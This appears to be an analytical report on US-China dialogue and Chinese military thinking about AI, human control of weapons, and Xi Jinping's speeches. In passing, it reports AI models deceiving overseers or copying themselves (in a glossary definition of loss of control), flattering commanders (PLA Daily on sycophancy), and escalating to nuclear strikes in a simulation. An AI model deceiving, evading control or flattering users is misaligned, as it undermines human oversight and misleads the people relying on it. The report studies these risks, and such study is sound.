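Neither glossary is official. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than the wording in either glossary. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) claimed that the American side does not use the concept of meaningful human control. That is wrong about the American glossary but close to true of the Pentagon's directive.

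The experts differ more on "loss of control". The American entry defines it as people no longer being able to direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. Chinese has no established definition of the term, so Li Qiang, the specialist in military law, started from what "control" means. Li (2025) suggested applying to AI two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. Under the stricter test, a state controls an action only if it directly ordered that action. Li's approach suits deciding who is responsible after something has gone wrong, whereas the American definition is about whether anyone can still stop the system.

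### Chinese proposals in 2025 and 2026

In his 2025 reply to Sisson, Sun argued that the degree of human control should depend on the field. For nuclear command, and for identifying targets in lethal operations, he said a person should either approve each step or supervise and be able to intervene. Some reconnaissance and supply systems could gradually begin to run without constant human control, as long as people could trace afterwards what the systems had done.

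Sun went further in the Tsinghua report of June 2026, in a chapter that he had first published on China-US Focus on 11 May, before Trump's visit to Beijing. He wrote that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is "unrealistic" and that both countries should consider what AI might contribute there. This area covers the sensors that warn of an attack, the networks that carry orders and the decision to launch. Sun would divide the process into steps, identify the risk in each one and draw red lines where both sides could accept them. His proposal is compatible with the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024, because that principle would still allow AI to sort the warnings and rank the options as long as a human made the decision.

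The Tsinghua authors disagree on how fast to go. Sun advises building on existing principles "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues", and sees more room for cooperation on civilian AI. Qi wants the two governments to treat military AI as a core security issue, on a par with nuclear weapons. He also proposes a deliberately limited crisis channel, which officials would use to establish whether a dangerous fault was real, faked or spreading, leaving blame for later. A standard message would give the time, the sector affected, any signs of fakery, how sure the sender was about the cause and what the sender had done to contain the problem.

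In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Sisson and Jiang each made proposals. Jiang wanted explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and health care. He also called for a military hotline for AI incidents, and for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

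AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who has doubts about a hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Qi's standard message might help a little, because officials could agree on its contents in advance. But a junior officer would still need permission to send it, which Qi and Jiang cannot grant.

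In a 2025 article in Chinese, Jiang and Ding Yi argue that American military AI threatens strategic stability and could provoke an arms race. They call for global rules and more cooperation with the United States, but they also urge China to considerably strengthen its own "intelligentized" combat capability. American strategists often give their own government similar advice. Jiang's Brookings proposals leave out this call for a stronger Chinese military.

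### What the talks have influenced

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the largest claim for the dialogue's influence, crediting five years of discussions with laying the groundwork for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Qi also writes that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example.

The claim is plausible because the participants had discussed human control of weapons for years, and CISS does research for the foreign ministry, so their ideas could reach the Chinese government. But Brookings is judging its own project, and the idea also reached Beijing by official routes. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Outsiders cannot tell how much the dialogue contributed without testimony or documents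 from the officials who negotiated the statement. The dialogue probably made the wording familiar to some of those officials' advisers.

Nobody has claimed that the more specific proposals succeeded. When AsiaOne reported on the September 2026 paper, neither government had publicly endorsed its recommendations. That November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Two months earlier, Jiang had asked for a shared definition of human control.

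## What do Chinese officers and arms makers expect AI to do in war?

Chinese officers and arms makers expect AI to speed up command, run swarms of cheap unmanned vehicles, and help China catch up with the United States without copying every American weapon. Many of them also doubt that the technology is ready. For years, PLA officers and defence engineers have written about poor data, weapons that nobody can test properly and commanders who trust software too much. Since 2025 they have raised similar worries about language models. But few conclude that China should hold back.

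### The lesson of AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reports that the match prompted high-level seminars in the PLA. One Chinese commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. A few months later, the Central Military Commission's joint operations command centre wrote that the victory "demonstrated the enormous potential of artificial intelligence in combat command", according to CNAS.

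Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, so strong players rely partly on judgment, as commanders do. That made AlphaGo's win impressive to soldiers. The comparison is limited, though, because Go players see the whole board, while a commander sees only part of the battlefield and faces an enemy who lies. Go's rules also never change, and AlphaGo could practise by playing itself millions of times, whereas a commander cannot replay a war.

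Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University who designed its first large computer wargaming system, argued in 2016 for moving quickly on AI. He thought an army could catch up in mechanisation by buying better equipment, and in information networks by giving them time to grow. But an army that fell behind in AI "may never catch up", he wrote, because a war might come first (quoted in Jinghan Zeng, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, 2025).

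### Ding Xiangrong and Zeng Yi at the Xiangshan Forum

Two speakers presented the optimistic case to foreigners in October 2018 at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing. According to CNAS, Major General Ding Xiangrong, deputy director of the Central Military Commission's General Office, said on 24 October that China aimed to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers", using a military revolution based on information and intelligent technology. This goal was fairly modest, and Ding worked close to the top command, so his statement is decent evidence of official thinking at the time.

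Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state arms maker Norinco, went much further the next day. "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting," he said. He called the growing military use of AI "inevitable" and predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. He compared existing machines to the human hand and future AI systems to the brain. He suggested that an "AI cluster" might replace the command structure that humans now dominate, but did not explain how it would work.

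### Faster command decisions

PLA writers often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, an idea they took from the American colonel John Boyd. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has understood the last move. A writer in PLA Daily (2021), the armed forces' official newspaper, gave these times for the cycle:

- about three days in the Gulf War of 1991
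- about three hours in Kosovo in 1999
- 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001
- 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003
- almost no delay in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

The writer concluded that decisions based on a commander's experience alone had become too slow. But these figures are weak evidence about AI. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the time needed to attack a target fell because one drone could carry both a camera and a missile, so its crew could fire as soon as they found a target. The figures also seem to describe attacks on single targets, and planning a campaign takes much longer.

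AI is also supposed to shorten planning. PLA researchers closely studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s project of the Pentagon's research agency. Kania describes it as an attempt to build software that would propose several courses of action to the commander, evaluate them and predict their consequences.

Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal China Military Science in 2026 that the PLA should collect huge amounts of combat data and display the situation in real time (Sizov 2026, in InternetUA's version of a Bloomberg report). Algorithms would then work out the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfolded. Other military scholars in the same issue described a smaller role for AI, helping commanders process information and make plans.

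In Taiwan's navy journal, Chang Chih-wei writes that two Chinese systems, whose names mean "War Skull" and "Prophet", can speed up decisions and infer the positions of forces they have not detected. If so, Taiwan would find it harder to protect its ships by hiding them. Chang proposes feeding such systems false data and deceiving them with decoys. Chinese authors also worry that such systems could be deceived in these ways.

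### Swarms of unmanned vehicles

A swarm is a group of drones or other unmanned vehicles that share information and divide up the work without a separate pilot for each one. If the enemy destroys some, the others can take over their tasks. Kania thought the PLA might use swarms against American aircraft carriers. The carriers' escorts have a limited number of expensive missiles to shoot at incoming threats, and they could use them all before the attacker ran out of cheap drones.

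The PLA also wants unmanned vehicles to fight alongside crewed ones. A writer in PLA Daily (2023) said a robot ground vehicle would have to keep up with crewed vehicles over the same terrain, and a drone would have to match the speed, height and manoeuvres of the aircraft beside it. It would also have to hold formation, avoid threats and carry out orders fairly independently. The writer admitted that existing unmanned platforms had little intelligence or autonomy.

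Communications are another problem. Bresnick (2024) found in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that Chinese experts worried that jamming would cut the links between drones and their controllers. A swarm depends even more on its network because its members have to exchange data constantly. Long-range links are difficult or impossible underwater. Some of these experts therefore want to give the vehicles more autonomy so that they can carry on when the link fails, although they would then be relying most on the software when nobody could correct it.

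### Leapfrog development

"Leapfrog development" is the idea that a latecomer can skip a stage of technology, as many countries with few landlines did by going straight to mobile phones. China's 2017 national AI plan called AI a "historic opportunity" for leapfrogging in national security, and Zeng Yi made the same claim at Xiangshan. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted" and compared leapfrogging to overtaking on a bend.

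A Chinese think tank scholar told CNAS that the United States may put too little money into cheaper systems that could make its aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and precision weapons obsolete. It has spent heavily on those weapons, and many companies and politicians want that spending to continue. China also has old equipment and interests to protect, but fewer people there doubt that much of the equipment needs replacing. China has therefore invested in systems such as cheap, long-range unmanned submarines that could threaten American carrier groups.

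The argument about spending is reasonable, since China might save money by building fewer carriers, but the comparison with phones is weak. A mobile network can work in a village that never had landlines, whereas military AI needs the sensors, communications and digital records that an army builds up in the previous stage. Bresnick cites a paper from the Dalian Naval Academy saying that some military data still existed only in hard copy. In its five-year plan for 2021–25, China told the PLA to develop mechanisation, information networks and AI together, so official policy did not rely on skipping a stage.

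### Were autonomous weapons commonplace by 2025?

Zeng Yi's forecast was wrong if a lethal autonomous weapon must select its own target and attack without further human action. It is more accurate if the term includes drones that finish an attack by themselves after a person has picked the target.

The best evidence for Zeng's view comes from Ukraine. In the PLA Daily article *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026) of the National Defense University describe two Russian attack drones, the Geran-2 and the Lancet. Li and Ji say a commander only has to set the area and the limits, and the drones can then search for targets and attack on their own.

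That may be true of some versions, but Russia generally did not use these drones that way. Most Geran-2s flew to coordinates that crews had entered before launch, and Lancet operators normally chose targets by watching video. Li and Ji also credit AI with coordinating more than a hundred Ukrainian drones in the "Spider's Web" raid on Russian bombers in June 2025. Ukraine's security service said people piloted those drones remotely, with software helping when the signal failed.

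By 2025 drones were everywhere at the front in Ukraine, and a growing number could lock on to a target a pilot had chosen and keep going despite jamming. Fully autonomous weapons had existed since at least the 1990s, when Israel developed the Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them. But fully autonomous weapons did a small part of the killing, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers were still fighting. Zeng gave no date for the battlefield without people, so that prediction could still come true.

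The performance of Chinese weapons is harder to check because China has not used them in a major war. The drone maker Ziyan sold its Blowfish A2, a small armed helicopter drone, to the United Arab Emirates and advertised that it "autonomously performs more complex combat missions". The 2023 admission in PLA Daily that unmanned platforms had little autonomy is probably better evidence than Ziyan's advertising, since the newspaper has no obvious reason to understate what Chinese equipment can do.

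### Three studies of Chinese writing

Conference speeches tend to favour confident people. Three studies looked instead at what officers, engineers and scholars wrote in Chinese for readers in their own field. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published two of them, Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) and Bresnick's study. The third is by Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University.

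| Study | Articles | Published | How the author chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 | 2016–2020 | Journal articles by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities |
| Bresnick | 130 read, 59 examined closely | 2020–2022 | Keywords on AI together with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability; the 59 discuss obstacles |
| Jinghan Zeng | 140 | 1988–2022 | Titles containing both "intelligent" and "military" |

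The Chinese writers Fedasiuk studied expected AI to help the PLA find, track and hit targets. They also thought it would make relations between nuclear powers less stable, by causing miscalculation or weakening a country's ability to retaliate. They were particularly afraid of American progress, such as an anti-ship missile that uses AI, and tended to overestimate it. CSET compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

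Jinghan Zeng found the same preoccupation with the United States. Ninety of the 140 articles mentioned it, and mentions of it outnumbered those of all other countries combined. Most authors wanted China to catch up quickly. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were a rare exception. In a 2022 article, they warned against reforming the army on the basis of vague ideas and "maximized imagination". They thought AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

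The writers Bresnick studied sound much more doubtful, partly because of how their articles were selected. Bresnick chose the 59 articles for closer analysis because they discuss obstacles, so they cannot show how common doubts were among Chinese experts. Zeng's search probably favored enthusiasts, since people who put "intelligent" and "military" in a title are often promoting the idea. Only 20 of Bresnick's 59 articles came from PLA-affiliated authors, and even they may not have known about the latest secret projects or been free to discuss them.

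All three studies are compatible with the view that the writers considered AI necessary and thought the United States was ahead, that many who looked closely at the technology found serious faults in it, and that most responded by asking for more research.

### What the doubters were worried about

Data was one of the biggest problems. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so it has little combat data to train AI on. Exercises are less intense than battle, so software trained on them may fail in a real war. Even data from a battle would be hard to label, because nobody can be sure what happened or whether the enemy was trying to deceive them. Some writers in Bresnick's study suggested generating artificial data or using methods that learn from few examples. These would ease the shortage, but simulated data would cover only what the simulation's designers thought to include.

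The authors also doubted whether soldiers could trust the results. Many AI systems cannot explain their recommendations, and an enemy can fool image recognition with small changes to the image. Some authors worried that AI could not tell civilians from combatants. Others feared that it would hit friendly forces or start a war by mistake.

More testing would reduce these risks, but the experts thought China's testing was inadequate. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous. The PLA also lacked common standards for judging the results. A drone that works alone may behave differently in a swarm, so engineers would have to test it again in the swarm, and then test the swarm with its sensors and communications.

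CSET identified a shortage of people with technical knowledge and security clearances as a major obstacle, along with poor access to data and a lack of advanced chips. China was still short of these chips in 2026, when military-linked university laboratories were trying to get them from the American company Nvidia.

Bresnick points out that the American military has many of the same problems, including unreliable AI and vulnerable networks. The lack of combat experience is more specific to China. These studies show what Chinese experts worried about up to 2022. The technology has changed a great deal since then, so some of the faults they describe may no longer exist.

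### Language models, agents and decision aids since 2025

PLA authors now discuss language models, which can summarise reports and draft plans in ordinary language, and agents, which are programs that use such a model to carry out a task in several steps. The first 2026 issue of the magazine Military Digest carried an article on how generative AI would "empower future warfare", according to the endnotes of Yuan (2026). Li and Ji described American agents that analyse public intelligence by themselves, and a Ukrainian decision aid called Marichka, which compares the forces on each side, estimates losses and puts several plans on a map. The Ukrainian commander still chooses the target, the timing and the troops.

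Li and Ji think intelligent systems will take over more routine work and leave commanders free for the main decisions. They also warn that when algorithms assess the results of a strike, speed will make any mistake worse. They want people to check the assessments, and they want records kept of who was responsible. Their examples are all foreign, so the article is better evidence of what PLA teachers admire in other armies than of what the PLA has built.

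Hu Xiaofeng, who had urged speed after AlphaGo, had become more cautious by January 2025. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), published in PLA Daily, he and his colleague Rong Ming thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities across most tasks, would change war more than earlier technologies had. But they feared that its opacity would create an "artificial intelligence fog" and that humans might be unable to control it. They mentioned an experiment in which language models playing governments suddenly launched nuclear attacks.

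Rong and Hu saw no easy answer to who should be allowed to fire. They argued that intelligent weapons will frighten an enemy much less if humans keep that power, but that giving it to machines means letting them decide who lives and dies. They concluded that AI "must remain subject to human control" and that China should embrace the technology and be careful with it.

Language models have also given PLA writers a new reason to worry about commanders' judgment. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong (Liu 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). A commander who expects an attack from the north might ask a model for an assessment and get his own guess back, presented as analysis. Human staff officers may flatter a superior too, but they can disagree with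 one another, whereas copies of the same model would probably all make the same mistake.

In November an article on People's Daily Online, reprinted from PLA Daily (2026), argued that AI had made uncertainty in command harder to see but had not removed it. Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan developed the point that December in *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* (2026). They warned that a constantly updated map can make commanders think they see everything, even though some of the data may be fake. They also described commanders who gradually come to depend on software and might even let it make the final decision. They advised treating the human as the last "gate" before action and taking back control whenever the system's orders conflict with the plan.

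### Who answers for the machine's choices?

When PLA Daily says who should have the final authority over AI, it usually names the human commander. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number saying explicitly that a human commander has the final authority over AI, or the responsibility for its use, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years. The share of these that affirmed the commander's role grew only from just under 5% to about 6%, so the newspaper repeated the principle more often mainly because it wrote more about AI.

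The justification is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. That is a good reason to name someone who will answer for an attack, but it does not ensure that this person can control it. An officer with a few seconds to approve a recommendation may be blamed for an error that nobody could have found in time. He may also be blamed if he rejects the advice and loses. Officers who fear punishment might then prefer to follow the machine, because they could at least say they had used the approved system.

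Human control also means different things to different PLA writers. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that at the end of 2024 PLA Daily favoured a model in which humans plan and AI executes. In Sun and Li's account, software drafts the plan and the commander approves it. Both models keep a person in charge, but the first could leave the choice of individual targets to a weapon.

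### Why the Party wants people in charge

The Communist Party has another reason to be careful with military AI, because its power depends on the army's obedience. PLA units have political commissars as well as commanders, and Party committees make the major decisions. The Party cannot train, promote or punish software as it does officers. Kania thought leaders who hesitate to give power to junior officers might also hesitate to give it to machines. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent took down two chatbots after they criticised the Party.

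Sun and Li come close to stating this concern when they warn that units acting autonomously without enough constraints could break the rules of engagement and even cross "political bottom lines". A drone that fired on a foreign ship could start a war the leadership had not chosen. But PLA Daily rarely bases the argument on Party control. In Lim's count, military reasons for human command outnumbered references to Party control by more than 20 to one. Lim adds that defending the commander's role also protects the standing of professional officers, whether against algorithms or politicians.

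Distrust of officers could also push the Party towards AI. With good software, a central command could watch every unit and bypass commanders it suspected of disloyalty or incompetence. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that corruption among senior officers might encourage this. Lim goes further, suggesting that Xi may be counting on AI to make up for the commanders he has purged. This is an inference about Xi's motives. Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders, though the newspaper would be unlikely to announce such a plan.

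If Xi did want this, the purges could make it harder. Frightened officers may exaggerate how ready their units are, and decision aids that use their reports would give bad advice. PLA Daily mentioned fabricated data 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. Lim found no article that linked the problem to the purges and to military AI. Systems that rely on cameras or sonar would be less affected, because they don't depend on what officers report.

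### Why speed may weaken human control

Some PLA writers have long expected human control to weaken regardless of what the leadership prefers. A writer in PLA Daily warned in 2020 that human supervision might shrink greatly or disappear, from battlefield tactics up to strategic decisions. The writer argued that no major power dares to fall behind, so each adopts systems it knows are unreliable. The writer called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts sensibly for itself and both end up worse off. The writer also feared, as Qi Haotian later did, that AI would tempt countries to strike first.

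Others used the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which people can no longer keep up. Humans would then move from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they supervise and can step in. Kania found PLA thinkers discussing this openly in 2017, but thought the army was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon.

Sun and Li propose that commanders delegate small decisions but keep control of the main actions and the limits on force. This could work for an operation that lasts hours, because a commander would have time to notice a problem and stop it. It is much less realistic for defence against incoming missiles. A crew may have only seconds to respond, so some ships already rely on automatic systems. Large swarms would put more units under the same time pressure, and their commanders would have to set the limits before the attack began.

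## What has Xi Jinping told the armed forces and the world about AI in war?

Xi has told the PLA to make more use of AI and unmanned systems, and he has told foreign audiences that humans must always keep AI under control. He has rarely combined the two messages. The published versions of his main orders to the armed forces contain no warning about what AI might do in a war, and his fullest public speech on the risks of AI does not mention armed forces.

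### Orders to the armed forces from 2017 to 2026

Xi called for speeding up "military intelligentization" in his 2017 report to the Party congress, a long report the general secretary delivers every five years. The call took up part of one sentence, and the only technology he named beside it was the information network that links the services in joint operations. The report's target dates were for modernisation as a whole. Xi wanted the PLA to finish mechanisation by 2020, largely complete its modernisation by 2035 and become a "world-class" force by mid-century.

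He was more specific in July 2020, on a visit to an air force university in Changchun. He said drones were profoundly changing war and that the PLA needed more research on unmanned combat and more training for drone specialists. That October the Party's Central Committee added a nearer deadline of 2027, the PLA's centenary year.

In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi asked the PLA to study how "informatized and intelligentized warfare" works, which implies that the PLA did not yet fully understand it. He also called for faster development of a specific kind of force, "unmanned intelligent combat forces" (无人智能作战力量), whereas in 2017 he had named only a process.

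In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026–30, which builds on recommendations that the Central Committee issued in October 2025. The committee again called for faster development of unmanned intelligent forces, and it added "counter-capabilities" (反制能力), meaning ways to stop an enemy's unmanned weapons. By then Russia and Ukraine had been attacking each other with drones on a huge scale for more than three years. The committee also told the PLA to make better use of its data and to build an "intelligentized military system".

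Xi repeated that last phrase at the Politburo session of 30 July 2026, but put the word "gradually" in front of it.

| Text | What it asks of the PLA | Technologies named | Deadlines in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress report, 2017 | Speed up military intelligentization | Information networks | 2020, 2035, mid-century |
| Congress report, 2022 | Study intelligentized warfare and speed up unmanned intelligent forces | Unmanned intelligent forces, information networks | 2027, 2035 |
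| Recommendations for the five-year plan, 2025 | Speed up the same forces and build an intelligentized military system | The same, plus counter-capabilities and data | 2027 |
| Politburo session, July 2026 | Strengthen military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and gradually build the system | Unmanned intelligent technologies, information networks | 2027, with "decisive progress" towards modernisation by 2030 |

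Over nine years Xi named more concrete technologies but used milder language. "Speed up" (加快) is in the first three texts. In July 2026 he used "strengthen" (加强) for the technologies and "gradually" (逐步) for the system. He may have been lowering expectations, perhaps because the PLA had made less progress than he wanted. The drafters may also have thought "gradually" was the natural word for a task lasting many years. The July text is an edited summary, so two changed words are weak evidence that Xi wants the PLA to slow down.

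Other parts of the July readout suggest that Xi was worried about whether what the PLA builds is well made, works and is free of corruption. According to Xinhua, he called fighting power the standard for judging modernisation, and asked for realistic testing and stricter supervision of major projects. These demands apply to all military projects, but they matter particularly for AI, because Chinese engineers had complained for years that nobody could test it properly.

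Xi has consistently stressed political loyalty. On 7 March 2026, he met the legislature's military delegates while it was considering the five-year plan. Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026) opens with his call to make full use of political loyalty as one of the military's "unique strengths".

### What has to be ready by 2027?

Xi has repeatedly told the PLA to reach its centenary goal on time. China has not published a list of what the goal includes. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had instructed the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. That November, according to an American official who briefed reporters, Xi told President Biden that China had no plan to attack in 2027 or 2035.

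Neither Xi nor the Central Committee sets a separate deadline for AI in these texts. When Xi spoke in July 2026, the PLA's 2027 centenary was only a year away, and a system that the PLA is to build "gradually" is unlikely to be finished by then. The 2027 goal is therefore a poor guide to when Xi expects the PLA to use AI in combat on a large scale.

### The Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time in 2026, giving the keynote speech to an audience that included foreign leaders and heads of international organisations. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that Xi's most detailed remarks on AI had previously come from study sessions, which outsiders know only from summaries. The state published the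 full text of the Shanghai speech.

Xi called on countries to share AI openly, keep it safe, respect one another's cultures while developing it, and agree on global rules. On safety, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency plans to "ensure that AI is always under human control," in the English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026). In the next sentence, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. China regularly makes this complaint about American restrictions on selling it chips, so Xi was criticizing Washington as well as warning about AI.

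Much of the rest was an offer to developing countries. Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years and said China would help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. He also celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

Xi said that the technological revolutions of the steam engine, electricity and the internet each brought a "giant leap" in economic and social development, and he did not mention any wars. Jack Ma also listed technological revolutions in his talks about a third world war, but he said that the first two had led to world wars.

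Xi could easily have brought up military AI when he mentioned the Global AI Governance Initiative in the speech. The initiative, which he announced in 2023, calls on all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI, but Xi did not repeat that request. The closest he came was asking how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and his question could apply to a bank, a hospital or a military headquarters.

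Xi ended his Shanghai speech with a warning about "loss of control" (失控). In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026), he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. He had used the word in January, at a Politburo session on future industries, but the published text of that speech applies it to technology in general (技术失控). Arcesati calls the Shanghai speech Xi's first known warning about loss of control specifically over AI.

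Arcesati is not sure Xi shares AI safety researchers' worry about systems that pursue their own goals. She sees one hint of it in his reference to "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), because an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, noticed that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only in passing. Lu thinks they have more reason to discuss safety now that Chinese models are close to the best in the world, but leaves open whether they will act.

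### The two July speeches side by side

Thirteen days after Shanghai, Xi spoke to the Politburo about the armed forces.

| | Shanghai, 17 July | Politburo session, 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's role | President, hosting foreign guests | Party leader and commander |
| What the public can read | The full speech | An edited summary |
| What he wanted from AI | Economic growth, benefits for poorer countries | Greater fighting power |
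| What must stay under control | AI, under humans | "The gun", under the Party |
| Dangers he named | Misuse, loss of control, a growing gap between rich and poor countries | Corruption |
| Missing from the published text | Armed forces, weapons and war | Human control of AI, accidents, escalation and the laws of war |

The full text of Xi's Shanghai speech is public, so it is certain that he left out the armed forces. The evidence from the Politburo session is weaker, because he may have discussed human control in a passage that the editors cut. If he did, they evidently thought it mattered less to the public than corruption or the holiday greetings to the troops.

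Xi demanded human control of machines in Shanghai and Party control of soldiers at the session. The two demands overlap, because a drone that attacked without human orders would also be outside the Party's control. Nothing in the published summary suggests that Xi made this connection.

### Do the two speeches contradict each other?

Xi did not explain what he meant by human control. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She also mentions an essay that the Party's theory journal published the day before the Shanghai speech. Taken at face value, she thinks, the essay suggests the Party may be moving towards a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI. An army could adopt a great deal of AI without violating such a broad principle.

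The principle also doesn't settle the cases on which the American and Chinese glossaries differ, such as a missile that selects which radar to attack, or an officer who approves targets too quickly to check them. It would clearly forbid a weapon that doesn't stop when ordered to, but no army wants such a weapon.

Xi's order of 30 July did not specifically demand weapons that choose their own targets. The Star's *Xi urges military to step up use of unmanned, AI technologies* (2026) made the order sound more radical by reporting that he wanted greater defence use of "autonomous" technologies, but the Chinese readout does not use that word. An order to build weapons that attack without any human decision would be much harder to reconcile with the Shanghai speech.

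On the other hand, Xi said "always" in Shanghai and made no exception for the military, so a Chinese officer or diplomat who wanted tighter limits could quote him. The PLA's English-language website published a summary of the speech the same evening. The summary, China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), includes the line on human control but leaves out the warning about loss of control. Two weeks later the same website published Xinhua's report of the Politburo session, which includes the sentence on unmanned intelligent technologies, so its editors apparently saw no conflict between that sentence and the line on human control.

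Xi was more precise about human control in his 2024 statement with Biden, which said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That makes the vagueness of the Shanghai speech look deliberate. Xi probably wanted a principle that China could promote abroad without specifying which weapons the PLA may build.

### Washington and Shenzhen

Xi repeated this message at the White House on 24 September 2026. Roll Call's *Amid surreal scenes, Trump flashes force and ‘friendship’ with China’s Xi* (2026) led with his call to keep AI "under human control". In Xinhua's Chinese text, Xi says that China and the United States are both major AI powers, with the ability and the responsibility to develop and manage AI well. He adds that they should ensure AI's development always stays under people's control and benefits people.

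This time Xi talked about both AI and the armed forces, but in different parts of the speech. He raised AI in a passage on cooperation, between mentions of American investment in China and the fight against drugs. Then, in a passage on peaceful coexistence, he said that the two militaries should hold regular talks and improve how they prevent crises and communicate during them, but he did not mention AI. A listener could easily conclude that Xi sees AI as a shared economic and social problem, separate from military crises.

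*Xi calls for 'healthy' competition between China and US* (Ruberry, 2026) draws on a line from the same passage. Xi said that competition should have limits and resemble a race in which each runner tries to overtake the other, not a fight that one of them must lose. In the Chinese text he is describing relations between the two countries in general, so it would be a stretch to read the line as approving or rejecting a race in military AI.

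Xi's caution stood out beside the views of his host, Donald Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's appeal for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs on AI, and another report, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Next to Trump, Xi could appear to be the responsible leader while giving up almost nothing, since he had not proposed a rule that would bind the PLA. His remarks are consistent with a wish to look responsible, sincere concern, or both.

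On 19 November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi again wanted the two countries to deal with AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Xi had also accepted a human role in military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail.

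### The Qiushi essay on AI that escapes human constraints

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party journal Qiushi ("Seeking Truth") published a much more alarming essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, signed Qing Yuan (青原). Qiushi is the Central Committee's theory journal and regularly prints Xi's speeches. It gives no post or biography for Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name, as Party publications often use them. An essay like this has less authority than a speech by Xi or a Central Committee decision, but Qiushi's editors would be unlikely to print a view on such a subject that the leadership found unacceptable.

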